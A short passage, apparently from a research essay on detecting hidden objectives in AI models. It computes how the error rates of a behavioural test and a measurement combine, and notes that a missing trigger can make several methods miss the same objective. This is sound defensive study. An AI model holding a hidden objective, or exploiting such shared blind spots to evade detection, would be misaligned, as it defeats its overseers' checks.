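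The measurements could also corroborate other evidence, although even this requires some knowledge of their errors. Suppose a behavioural test has the same error rates as in the example, 30% and 5%, and a model passes both the test and the measurement. If their errors are independent, the probability of a hidden objective falls from 10% to about 1.1%. If they always err on the same models, the probability after both passes is 3.4%, the same as after one. Some overlap is likely, since redundant components or a missing trigger can cause several methods to miss the same objective. A calibration should therefore record which planted objectives each method missed, as well as how many.
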